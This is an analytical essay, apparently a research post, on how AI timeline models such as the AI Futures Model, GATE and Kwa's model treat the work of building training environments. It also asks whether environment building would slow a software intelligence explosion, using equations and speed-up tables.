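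A time horizon may be the wrong measure, though. Much of an environment's code is easily checked software, and Greenblatt thought models could already handle month-long tasks of that kind. Yet METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and an evaluation, like a training environment, needs tasks and a way to score them. METR may have set a higher standard than most training tasks need to meet, but the result suggests that models can write the software long before they can judge which tasks are worth setting and whether a high score means the work was done well.

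## How AI timeline models treat the work of building environments

Forecasters usually predict when AI will automate AI research by listing the inputs to that research and projecting how fast each will grow. If good environments are a scarce input, a forecast that omits them may put the date too early. None of the models compared here has a separate term for environments, so another term has to account for what building them contributes to the predicted progress.

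The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, released the most detailed of these models, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also explains the simpler models behind *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI and automation reinforce each other across the whole economy. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. Other forecasters simply extend a trend, such as the growth in METR's time horizon.

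| Forecast | Separate term? | What absorbs the work | Who does the work | Once AI automates coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | No | Growth in software efficiency | Unspecified; the model's workers are coders and researchers | Speeds up in step with other research |
| *AI 2027* forecasts | No | The time human researchers would need | Human researchers, then AI | Shrinks by the same factor as other research |
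| *GATE* | No | Spending on software research | Anyone the money can hire | Grows with investment |
| Kwa's model | No | Research labour and software efficiency | People, on whatever AI can't yet do | AI takes over a growing share, but never all of it |
| Trend extrapolation | No | The slope of the trend | Unspecified | The trend continues |

### Where an hour of environment building goes

The AI Futures Model measures capability by effective compute, the amount of training compute that developers would need to match a given model using present-day methods. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by software efficiency, $S$. Researchers raise $S$ by running experiments:

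$$X = \left(a\,K^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad R = T \times X, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\,R.$$

Coding labour $L$, from people and AI together, and the compute available for experiments, $K$, combine into experiment throughput $X$. Multiplying $X$ by research taste $T$, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, gives research effort $R$. The exponent $\beta$ sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If $\beta$ were 0.5, software four times as efficient would need twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

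Coding labour and compute both have diminishing returns before they enter the formula. A hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as many, because they get in each other's way, and ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The forecasters also set $\rho$ slightly below zero, so neither input can fully replace the other. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times. Any gain in effective compute then speeds up research further, because it lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste.

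Suppose a company builds a copy of an accounting program and a set of tasks to go with it. In a timeline model, the engineer who writes the program supplies coding labour, the trial rollouts use experiment compute, and deciding that the next AI should learn accounting takes research taste. But the accountant who writes the tasks is neither a coder nor an AI researcher, so her work has no place in the chain. The finished environment isn't an experiment, so its benefit appears only at the end, when an AI trained in it gets more capability from the same compute. The timeline model counts that gain as higher software efficiency.

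The company in the model also can't choose between spending on environments and spending on chips, because the model divides compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders, and has no budget for environments. The model therefore can't be used to work out whether another million dollars would do more good if spent on environments instead of chips.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes progress in data to be proportional to progress in algorithms. A simple extension shows what this leaves out. Let $w$ be the share of software progress that comes from better data, including environments, and let $g_A$ and $g_D$ be the rates at which algorithms and data improve. Then software improves at the rate

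$$g_S = (1-w)\,g_A + w\,g_D.$$

If AI makes algorithmic research three times as fast, then under the proportional assumption data also improves three times as fast, and the overall rate triples. If data instead keeps improving at its old pace, the overall rate rises by a factor of 2.6 when $w$ is 0.2, 2 when $w$ is 0.5, and 1.4 when $w$ is 0.8.

Nobody has a good estimate of $w$. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data, which would put $w$ above a half. But that share covers all training data, including text, so the part due to environments would be smaller. One commenter on the AI Futures Model offered evidence against a very high $w$. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants had cut the training time about 25-fold in under two years through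 improvements other than data. But the contest concerns pretraining, so it doesn't show how much progress in reinforcement learning came from better tasks.

### Adjustments made by hand

Lifland accounts for data outside the model's equations, by adjusting its forecast. With his parameters, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He did not say how much of the roughly year-and-a-half shift was due to data.

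A commenter argued that the difficulty of building benchmarks for long tasks would also make it harder to improve the models. One of the forecasters replied that his adjustment for data covered this, and that he had also set the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last higher than he otherwise would have. Ten doublings take ten times the effort of the first if every doubling takes the same effort, but only 6.5 times as much if each takes 10% less than the one before.

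The difficulty of making long tasks has a small influence on the model, through a parameter that also represents several other things. That parameter can change the forecast more than any other. Kwa notes that it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, relies on environments more openly when he explains his intuitions. He finds it plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research if they trained on far more varied environments, many with much longer tasks. He adds that being able to build new environments quickly and train on them might make up for models' inability to learn on the job. This would answer Dwarkesh Patel's objection, but it depends on the supply of environments, and the model has no term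 for that supply.

### What changed in 2026

The forecasts changed more than the treatment of data did. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. In August 2026, the project made larger changes to the model, but Lifland repeated his statement about data word for word.

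Before August, the forecasters used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August they added two alternatives, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to about May 2028.

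All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But this agreement is weak evidence that a shortage of environments won't delay progress, because time horizons, uplift and revenue all grew while laboratories were buying more and better environments. If the supply of environments stopped growing, all three trends could slow together.

The group also began to simulate the leading company's training run, because software improvements have no effect until a model is trained with them. This simulation would be a natural place to include a stock of tasks, but the forecasters describe the change only in terms of software and compute. They do say that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

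### Researcher time, research dollars and leftover tasks

The earlier models behind *AI 2027* had even fewer components that could represent the work of building environments. One extended the time-horizon trend and treated labour as the only input to software progress, leaving out compute for experiments. For progress after AI had taken over coding, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up from AI. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also describes this forecast as based on estimates of how long the research would take humans without AI.

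Those estimates included any time spent building environments. With a tenfold speed-up, a year of that work would take about five weeks, whether it was spent writing code or waiting for accountants to check each other's tasks. The AI Futures Model later delayed the median date for a similar milestone by up to five years. The forecasters attribute about two of these years to a smaller effect from early automation, about one each to revised parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiment compute, and none to data.

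*GATE* is the only one of these models in which paying an accountant could count directly as research. Its equation for software efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda},$$

where $I$ is spending on software research, $\theta$ sets its basic effectiveness, and $\phi$ sets whether progress gets harder or easier over time. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times the spending doubles the growth rate. The equation tracks dollars instead of workers, so a company's payments to an environment vendor could be part of $I$. The drawback is that a dollar for tasks then does as much good as a dollar for any other software research. *GATE* makes compute more expensive when investors try to expand it quickly, to represent slow factory construction and supply shortages. There is no similar penalty for expanding a workforce of task writers too quickly.

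The paper lists the omission of data production as a limitation of the model and warns that this could make the predicted automation dates too early, especially for work that needs physical experiments. The concern was mainly that public text would run out. Epoch AI also tells users that the model assumes capabilities improve only through more computation and better algorithms, and that its results are not Epoch's own forecasts. Ege Erdil, who started the project, Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated it, and Matthew Barnett, who contributed to the writing, all later argued at Mechanize that environments were a bottleneck.

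Kwa's model handles the work differently. He writes software progress as

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 90% of them, each of the others gets ten times as much human labour as before. If environment building is one of the tasks AI can't do, it benefits from this shift. But a programmer whose job AI has taken over can't necessarily write good tasks for accountants, and Kwa's formula treats all research labour as interchangeable. He also lets $f$ approach 100%, so a permanently human part of environment building would make his forecast of 99% automation in 2032 too optimistic if it took up more than 1% of the work.

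### Trends that already include environments

Greenblatt argues that better environments are already part of the trend. If so, a forecaster who extends the trend implicitly assumes that the supply of environments will keep growing as before. Kwa, for example, assumes that software efficiency was rising fivefold a year in January 2026, and by then laboratories had already been expanding their supply of environments.

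Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on environments this year and doubles the amount every year. It would spend $16 billion four years from now and $256 billion eight years from now. If two-thirds of the money goes to experts at $100 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 3,300 full-time workers for a year, $16 billion for 53,000, and $256 billion for more than 850,000. A rich laboratory might manage $16 billion, which is less than the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, but finding and supervising 850,000 experts looks much harder.

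Now suppose that the spending has to stop growing after four years. Let $M$ be the number of years until some milestone if the trend continues, and $s$ the share of all progress that depends on the growth of this spending. For a milestone more than four years away, the new waiting time is

$$M' = 4 + \frac{M-4}{1-s}.$$

| Years to milestone on trend | If 10% of progress depends on it | If 30% | If 50% |
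|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 16 |

The limit does not delay a milestone three years away, but it can delay one ten years away by several months to six years. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 therefore has less reason to worry about this limit than one who expects it in the late 2030s. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because flat spending of $16 billion a year would still add many tasks. Automation could also make tasks cheaper, so that supply kept growing after spending levelled off.

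Doubling the budget might also be too little. Kokotajlo points out that METR's evaluation tasks get exponentially more expensive as they get exponentially longer. The same could be true of training tasks. If time horizons double every four months, as they seemed to during the recent expansion of reinforcement learning, they grow eightfold in a year. If the cost per hour of task time stayed the same, a laboratory would need eight times the budget to get the same number of training tasks at the new length. Using existing software as a reference program, as Mechanize proposes, could make costs rise more slowly than task length.

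Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on whether the recent pace lasts. In December 2025, his version of the model put the Automated Coder in 2034 if the time horizon grew at a constant exponential rate, and in 2030 with the faster four-month doubling time. He expected the faster pace to fade once reinforcement learning used most of the training compute, and a shortage of environments could end it sooner.

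Past technologies give some support to both ways of forecasting. Commenters on the AI Futures Model discussed a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues. The study compared a rule in which technologies improve steadily over time with one in which improvement depends on how much people have produced. Both rules fitted about equally well because production usually grew exponentially, although the production rule did slightly better. For computer chips up to 2010, one commenter found that calendar time fitted slightly better than cumulative investment. Such data can't easily separate the two rules while inputs grow steadily, but the rules give different predictions when input growth slows, which is the case that matters for environments.

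### Whether to add a term

Kwa argues for fewer parameters, because a complex model can be more sensitive to its assumptions, fit past data too closely and be harder to understand. The *GATE* paper makes a similar point about complexity and says that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, which extends current trends to the end of the decade, says that finding enough data may be challenging but predicts that synthetic and multimodal data will solve the problem. Lifland adds that data could be more or less of a bottleneck than his model assumes.

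A critic of the AI Futures Model thought the forecasters were extrapolating from gains that laboratories could make only once. He cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that laboratories were spending single-digit billions of dollars on human-made data, and argued that replacing casual forum posts with expert solutions improves models but can't go on indefinitely. One of the forecasters replied that he valued this kind of reasoning but gave more weight to trends, because simple extrapolations, such as predicting human-level AI from the computing power of the brain, had done fairly well.

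That record is a reason to trust the trend for a few years, but it provides little evidence about an input that laboratories only recently started buying in large amounts. Kwa predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall", which could happen if laboratories found nothing new worth spending money on. A lasting shortage of good environments could contribute to such a wall.

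To model the supply of useful tasks separately, forecasters would have to guess how fast it is growing and how much each doubling adds to capability. Even a guess would have some value as its own parameter, because critics could change it and see how far the forecast date moved. They can't do that with Lifland's adjustment, which combines data bottlenecks with unknown mistakes in the model.

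## Whether environment building would slow an AI-driven research takeoff

Once AI automates AI research, progress could accelerate through a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do research faster, and capability rises rapidly on a roughly fixed stock of chips. But if every improvement also needs new environments, and people still have to build them, progress can't go much faster than they can build.

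Forethought, a research organisation, concludes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that shortages of data, including environments, would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. It would be surprised if these shortages made an explosion take more than twice as long, though this figure is a judgement and isn't based on a model.

### Three kinds of data at three stages

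Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company short of *quantity* needs more of the same kind of data, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty. A company short of *quality* needs data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as harder coding environments. A company short of *coverage* has no data on some skill. For example, it may have many finished financial models but no record of how an expert builds one in Excel.

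| Stage | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AI matches people at AI research | Already reduces gains from larger pretraining runs | Same | May require environments for most research tasks |
| Software intelligence explosion | No significant limit | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | New methods make human-made data less useful |
| Spread to the rest of the economy | – | – | Missing for most jobs at first, but quick to collect |

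Forethought is least optimistic about the period before the explosion, when it thinks the automation of AI research could be significantly delayed. Skills learned by reinforcement learning still transfer only to a limited extent, so a company might have to record its researchers' screens or build environments for most of what they do. A shortage of environments could therefore postpone a takeoff by years even if the claim in the paper's title is true.

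In this account, the explosion begins when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Using both might then give the company ten times the research labour, because people could leave execution to the AI systems and concentrate on direction. If about half of research progress depends on labour and the rest on computing power, software would improve roughly three times as fast ($10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$).

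Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much from then on. Better software, by definition, gets the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. But some improvements help only in larger training runs. Forethought grants that this could block an explosion, and counts it as a limit on compute. The argument about quantity is less reassuring for environments than for text, because tasks become too easy as models improve. Even a laboratory that didn't need more environments would still need harder tasks, which in Forethought's terms is a problem of quality.

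### When there are no better experts to hire

Much of today's high-quality data comes from people. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Mechanize starts from software people have already written. Forethought calls the best data easily obtainable from human skill or products the *human-quality ceiling*. Past that level, a company can't hire someone who already knows how to do better. AI has to work out demonstrations better than any it has seen, which takes a long time and scarce compute, and design environments that teach it to write better software than exists.

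Forethought expects AI systems to take over environment building. They can write tests and rubrics and build environments for tasks they do badly, with help from human experts until fairly deep into the takeoff. Experts already build some environments for tasks beyond their own ability, so a successful attempt by the AI is better than anything a person could have demonstrated.

The work would still be harder than hiring experts. Forethought illustrates the effect with an intelligence explosion that would take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The extra difficulty might lengthen these steps to six months and one and a half months. Each step would take 50% longer, but the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

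This works because the delay is proportional. Suppose instead that people need a month to build and check the environments for each step, however capable the AI is. The two steps then take five months and two months. Progress still speeds up, but no later step can take less than a month, even if the rest of the research takes a day. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on environment building speeding up along with the rest of the research.

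Models can already generate working environments very cheaply, but they often get the tasks or checks wrong. An AI that matched people at AI research overall would presumably do better. But Forethought expects such an AI to be much stronger than people at some parts of research and much weaker at others, and designing environments could be one of the weak parts.

The ceiling might also matter less than this suggests. Data in many fields has been approaching it for some time, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Forethought also considers the possibility that progress beyond the ceiling would be faster than past trends imply, because data may get steadily harder to improve on the way to the ceiling, and the trends would already include that growing difficulty. It thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

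### New methods that nobody has written about

AI systems learned today's research methods from millions of articles, forum answers and programs. If they invent a new way to train models, there will be no such material about it, and environments built around the old methods will be less useful. Current language models learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as many tokens as a person ever processes, so a few papers wouldn't be enough for them to learn the new method. An AI that matches people at using today's methods could therefore be worse than they are at using a method it invented.

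Forethought calls this burden the *paradigm tax*. AI systems could overcome it by generating many examples of the new method in use, or by becoming more *sample-efficient*, which means learning more from less data. The tax disappears once they learn new methods as easily as old ones. Forethought expects training to become about as sample-efficient as human learning only late in the explosion.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned whether an explosion could get far enough to make AI learn more efficiently. The reader argued that good research judgement has to keep up with a moving field, which means learning from few examples. They therefore saw a good chance that a meaningful explosion is difficult or impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people.

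### What happens if a fifth of the work stays slow

Suppose building environments takes 20% of research labour. If AI does the other 80% instantly but environment building stays at human speed, a project that took 100 days still takes 20, so research can speed up at most fivefold. If AI also makes environment building four times as fast, that work takes five days and the limit rises to twentyfold.

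More generally, if environment building is a share $s$ of the work and becomes $k$ times as fast, while the rest becomes $m$ times as fast, the whole speeds up by

$$V = \frac{1}{s/k + (1-s)/m}.$$

The table uses a share of 20%.

| Speed-up of other research | Environments at human speed | Environments 4 times as fast | Environments 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
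| 10 times | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 17 | 36 |
| No limit | 5 | 20 | 50 |

If the other work becomes 100 times as fast and environment building stays at human speed, environment building takes up 96% of the remaining time. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes that AI research becomes about 25 times as fast once AI can outperform people at all of it, and faster still after that. With these shares, a 25-fold speed-up would require environment building to become at least five times as fast, even if everything else took no time.

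The calculation treats the division of labour as fixed, but researchers whose other work AI has taken over could build environments. If all of them did, five times as many people would be building environments. If they were as good at it as the current builders and didn't get in each other's way, the limit would rise from 5 to 25. This is most plausible when the environments are for AI research, because the researchers are experts in that subject.

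The laboratory could also turn to improvements that need few new environments, such as faster code for its chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might produce only a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient and can't improve the other, total efficiency only roughly doubles. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, chip code that already runs at 50% of the maximum speed can at most double in speed.

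The formula also assumes that environment building and other research happen one after the other, but a laboratory can build environments while it runs experiments, or stockpile them before the explosion starts. A stockpile would help until the models became too capable to learn much from it, which might happen quickly in an explosion.

The 20% figure is only an illustration. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 Transformer article, mentions guesses that generating data takes around 20% of laboratories' compute, which isn't the same as a share of labour. Cunningham and colleagues found very little public information even on how much laboratories spend on data.

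### The case for a stronger brake

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expected that, by the time AI automates AI research, laboratories would have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments covering every aspect of knowledge work. The reader gave this as a main reason not to expect a takeoff driven by software alone. If progress has depended on buying so much outside work, faster research inside a data centre won't replace that work.

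The spending is plausible, since a laboratory that spent $1 billion in 2026 and doubled the amount each year would have spent $31 billion by the end of 2030. But large past spending is, on its own, weak evidence that environment building would slow a takeoff, because the laboratory keeps what it bought and most environments for office work aren't needed to automate AI research. The case for a slowdown is stronger if each further gain in AI research requires a comparable new purchase.

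Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, made a related case against *AI 2027* in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that most AI research lacks simple verification. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and try them out. When he worked on the model Tülu 3, a small set of generated instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics and reasoning too. Lambert called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily optimising a score. He also expected reinforcement learning in new fields to advance as slowly as robotics has.

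One of Lambert's readers replied that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. It assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from an AI that can do all the coding to one that can do all the research. The dispute is then whether five years is enough.

Some evidence has since supported Lambert's claim that data drives progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Ho and Whitfill had written in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that a software intelligence explosion could be less likely if most software progress came from better data.

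The experiment used small pretraining runs and no environments, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Greenblatt also pointed out that automated researchers could test many improvements in data by training models on different versions and comparing the results. Progress in data might then speed up as much as other research. The same method works for environments if the laboratory has a sound test of the skill it wants, though each comparison requires a training run.

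Hiring is a more immediate limit, according to Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a supplier to several leading AI companies. His company builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. He told Transformer that only so many top specialists in such attacks are available to hire, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". He was describing current methods and said that this could change. It would have to change early in an explosion for Forethought to be right about the later steps.

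Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that missing data could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he expects AI companies would need months of recordings, and that their first attempt to learn from them would fail. The TSMC example is less relevant to a software explosion, which by definition uses a roughly fixed stock of chips. But Reed's point also applies to tacit knowledge inside AI companies, such as how to run large computing clusters or coordinate dozens of research projects.

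Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to quantify a shortage, although their own calculation has no figure for data. They calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent effect was at most 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers who said Claude made them four times as productive, over a period when its index score rose by 16 points.

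Their figures imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If a shortage of environments cut that gain to 2.25 points, the required effect would double to about 31%. If better environments raised the gain above 4.5 points, the required effect would fall. Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to either case. They list dependence on data among the best evidence against acceleration, but add that companies may be able to automate the supply of post-training data. They think people are only beginning to learn how to build better environments, and that AI could help design future ones.

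### AI research as its own training ground

Environments for AI research are unusually easy to build because the laboratory already owns the programs, the computers and the records of past experiments, and it employs the experts. Many experiments also produce a score as part of their results, such as how fast a program runs or how well a newly trained model predicts text. A company that wants to train a model for hospital administration has to build or buy almost all of this.

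Scoring can still be expensive. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times and a GPU-hour costs $2. If testing faster chip code takes one GPU for a minute, scoring all the attempts costs about $2. If judging a new model design takes 1,000 GPU-hours, scoring all 64 costs $128,000. So in AI research, a shortage of environments can turn into a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less in designing new models.

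A good automatic score doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from one run, so the plateau may not be typical. If it is, a lack of good ideas limited these agents more than a lack of environments.

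The next table compares kinds of work by what it takes to score an attempt. The times are rough guesses.

| Work | Where a model can practise | What scores the attempt | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up chip code | The laboratory's computers | Running time | Minutes |
| Improving a training method | The laboratory's computers | Tests of the trained model | Hours to weeks |
| Choosing a research direction | The laboratory | Later research results | Months |
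| Bookkeeping | Copied or real software | Final records and expert-written checks | Minutes, once the checks exist |
| Raising money from investors | Real negotiations | Whether they invest | Weeks to months |

Skills near the top of the table should improve first. An explosion could therefore produce AI that is far better than people at optimising code but still mediocre at choosing research directions or raising money. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. In their model, the narrow ones can accelerate while the broad ones don't, for instance because data is scarce. They expect faster progress in software, games and mathematics than in messier fields.

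### From the data centre to other jobs

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this gap would persist. He says code is an exception because a programmer's work is itself text, and the internet is full of it. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice, which he compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Greater sample efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. A simulation doesn't help much either if success depends on what customers, voters or opponents will do, because AI in a data centre can't check whether its simulated people behave like real ones. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence would require years of AI use throughout the economy.

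Forethought agrees that AI would lack data for most jobs when the explosion ended, but expects it to learn them quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. A highly sample-efficient AI could learn from that without millions of practice attempts. If AI learned this way, no one would ever need to build environments for every occupation. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

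That schedule depends on companies sharing their data. Many now refuse, because an AI trained on it could help their competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay them enough to share it, or train a separate AI for each company and use that company's data only there. It admits that the bargaining could fail. If three firms' data is worth much more combined, each may hold out, hoping to sell last and name its price.

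Both sides also have to explain how an AI would know that it had found a better way to learn. Forethought points out that a learning method often transfers well between fields, even though a trained model transfers poorly. AlphaZero's method could master both chess and Go, but a network trained on one game couldn't play the other. Forethought suggests developing a method on mathematics and code, then testing how quickly it learns unfamiliar digital work, such as specialised accounting software or old government computer systems. Reed doubts that researchers could choose between learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought's test also needs such a set, though perhaps a much smaller one than training on every job would require.
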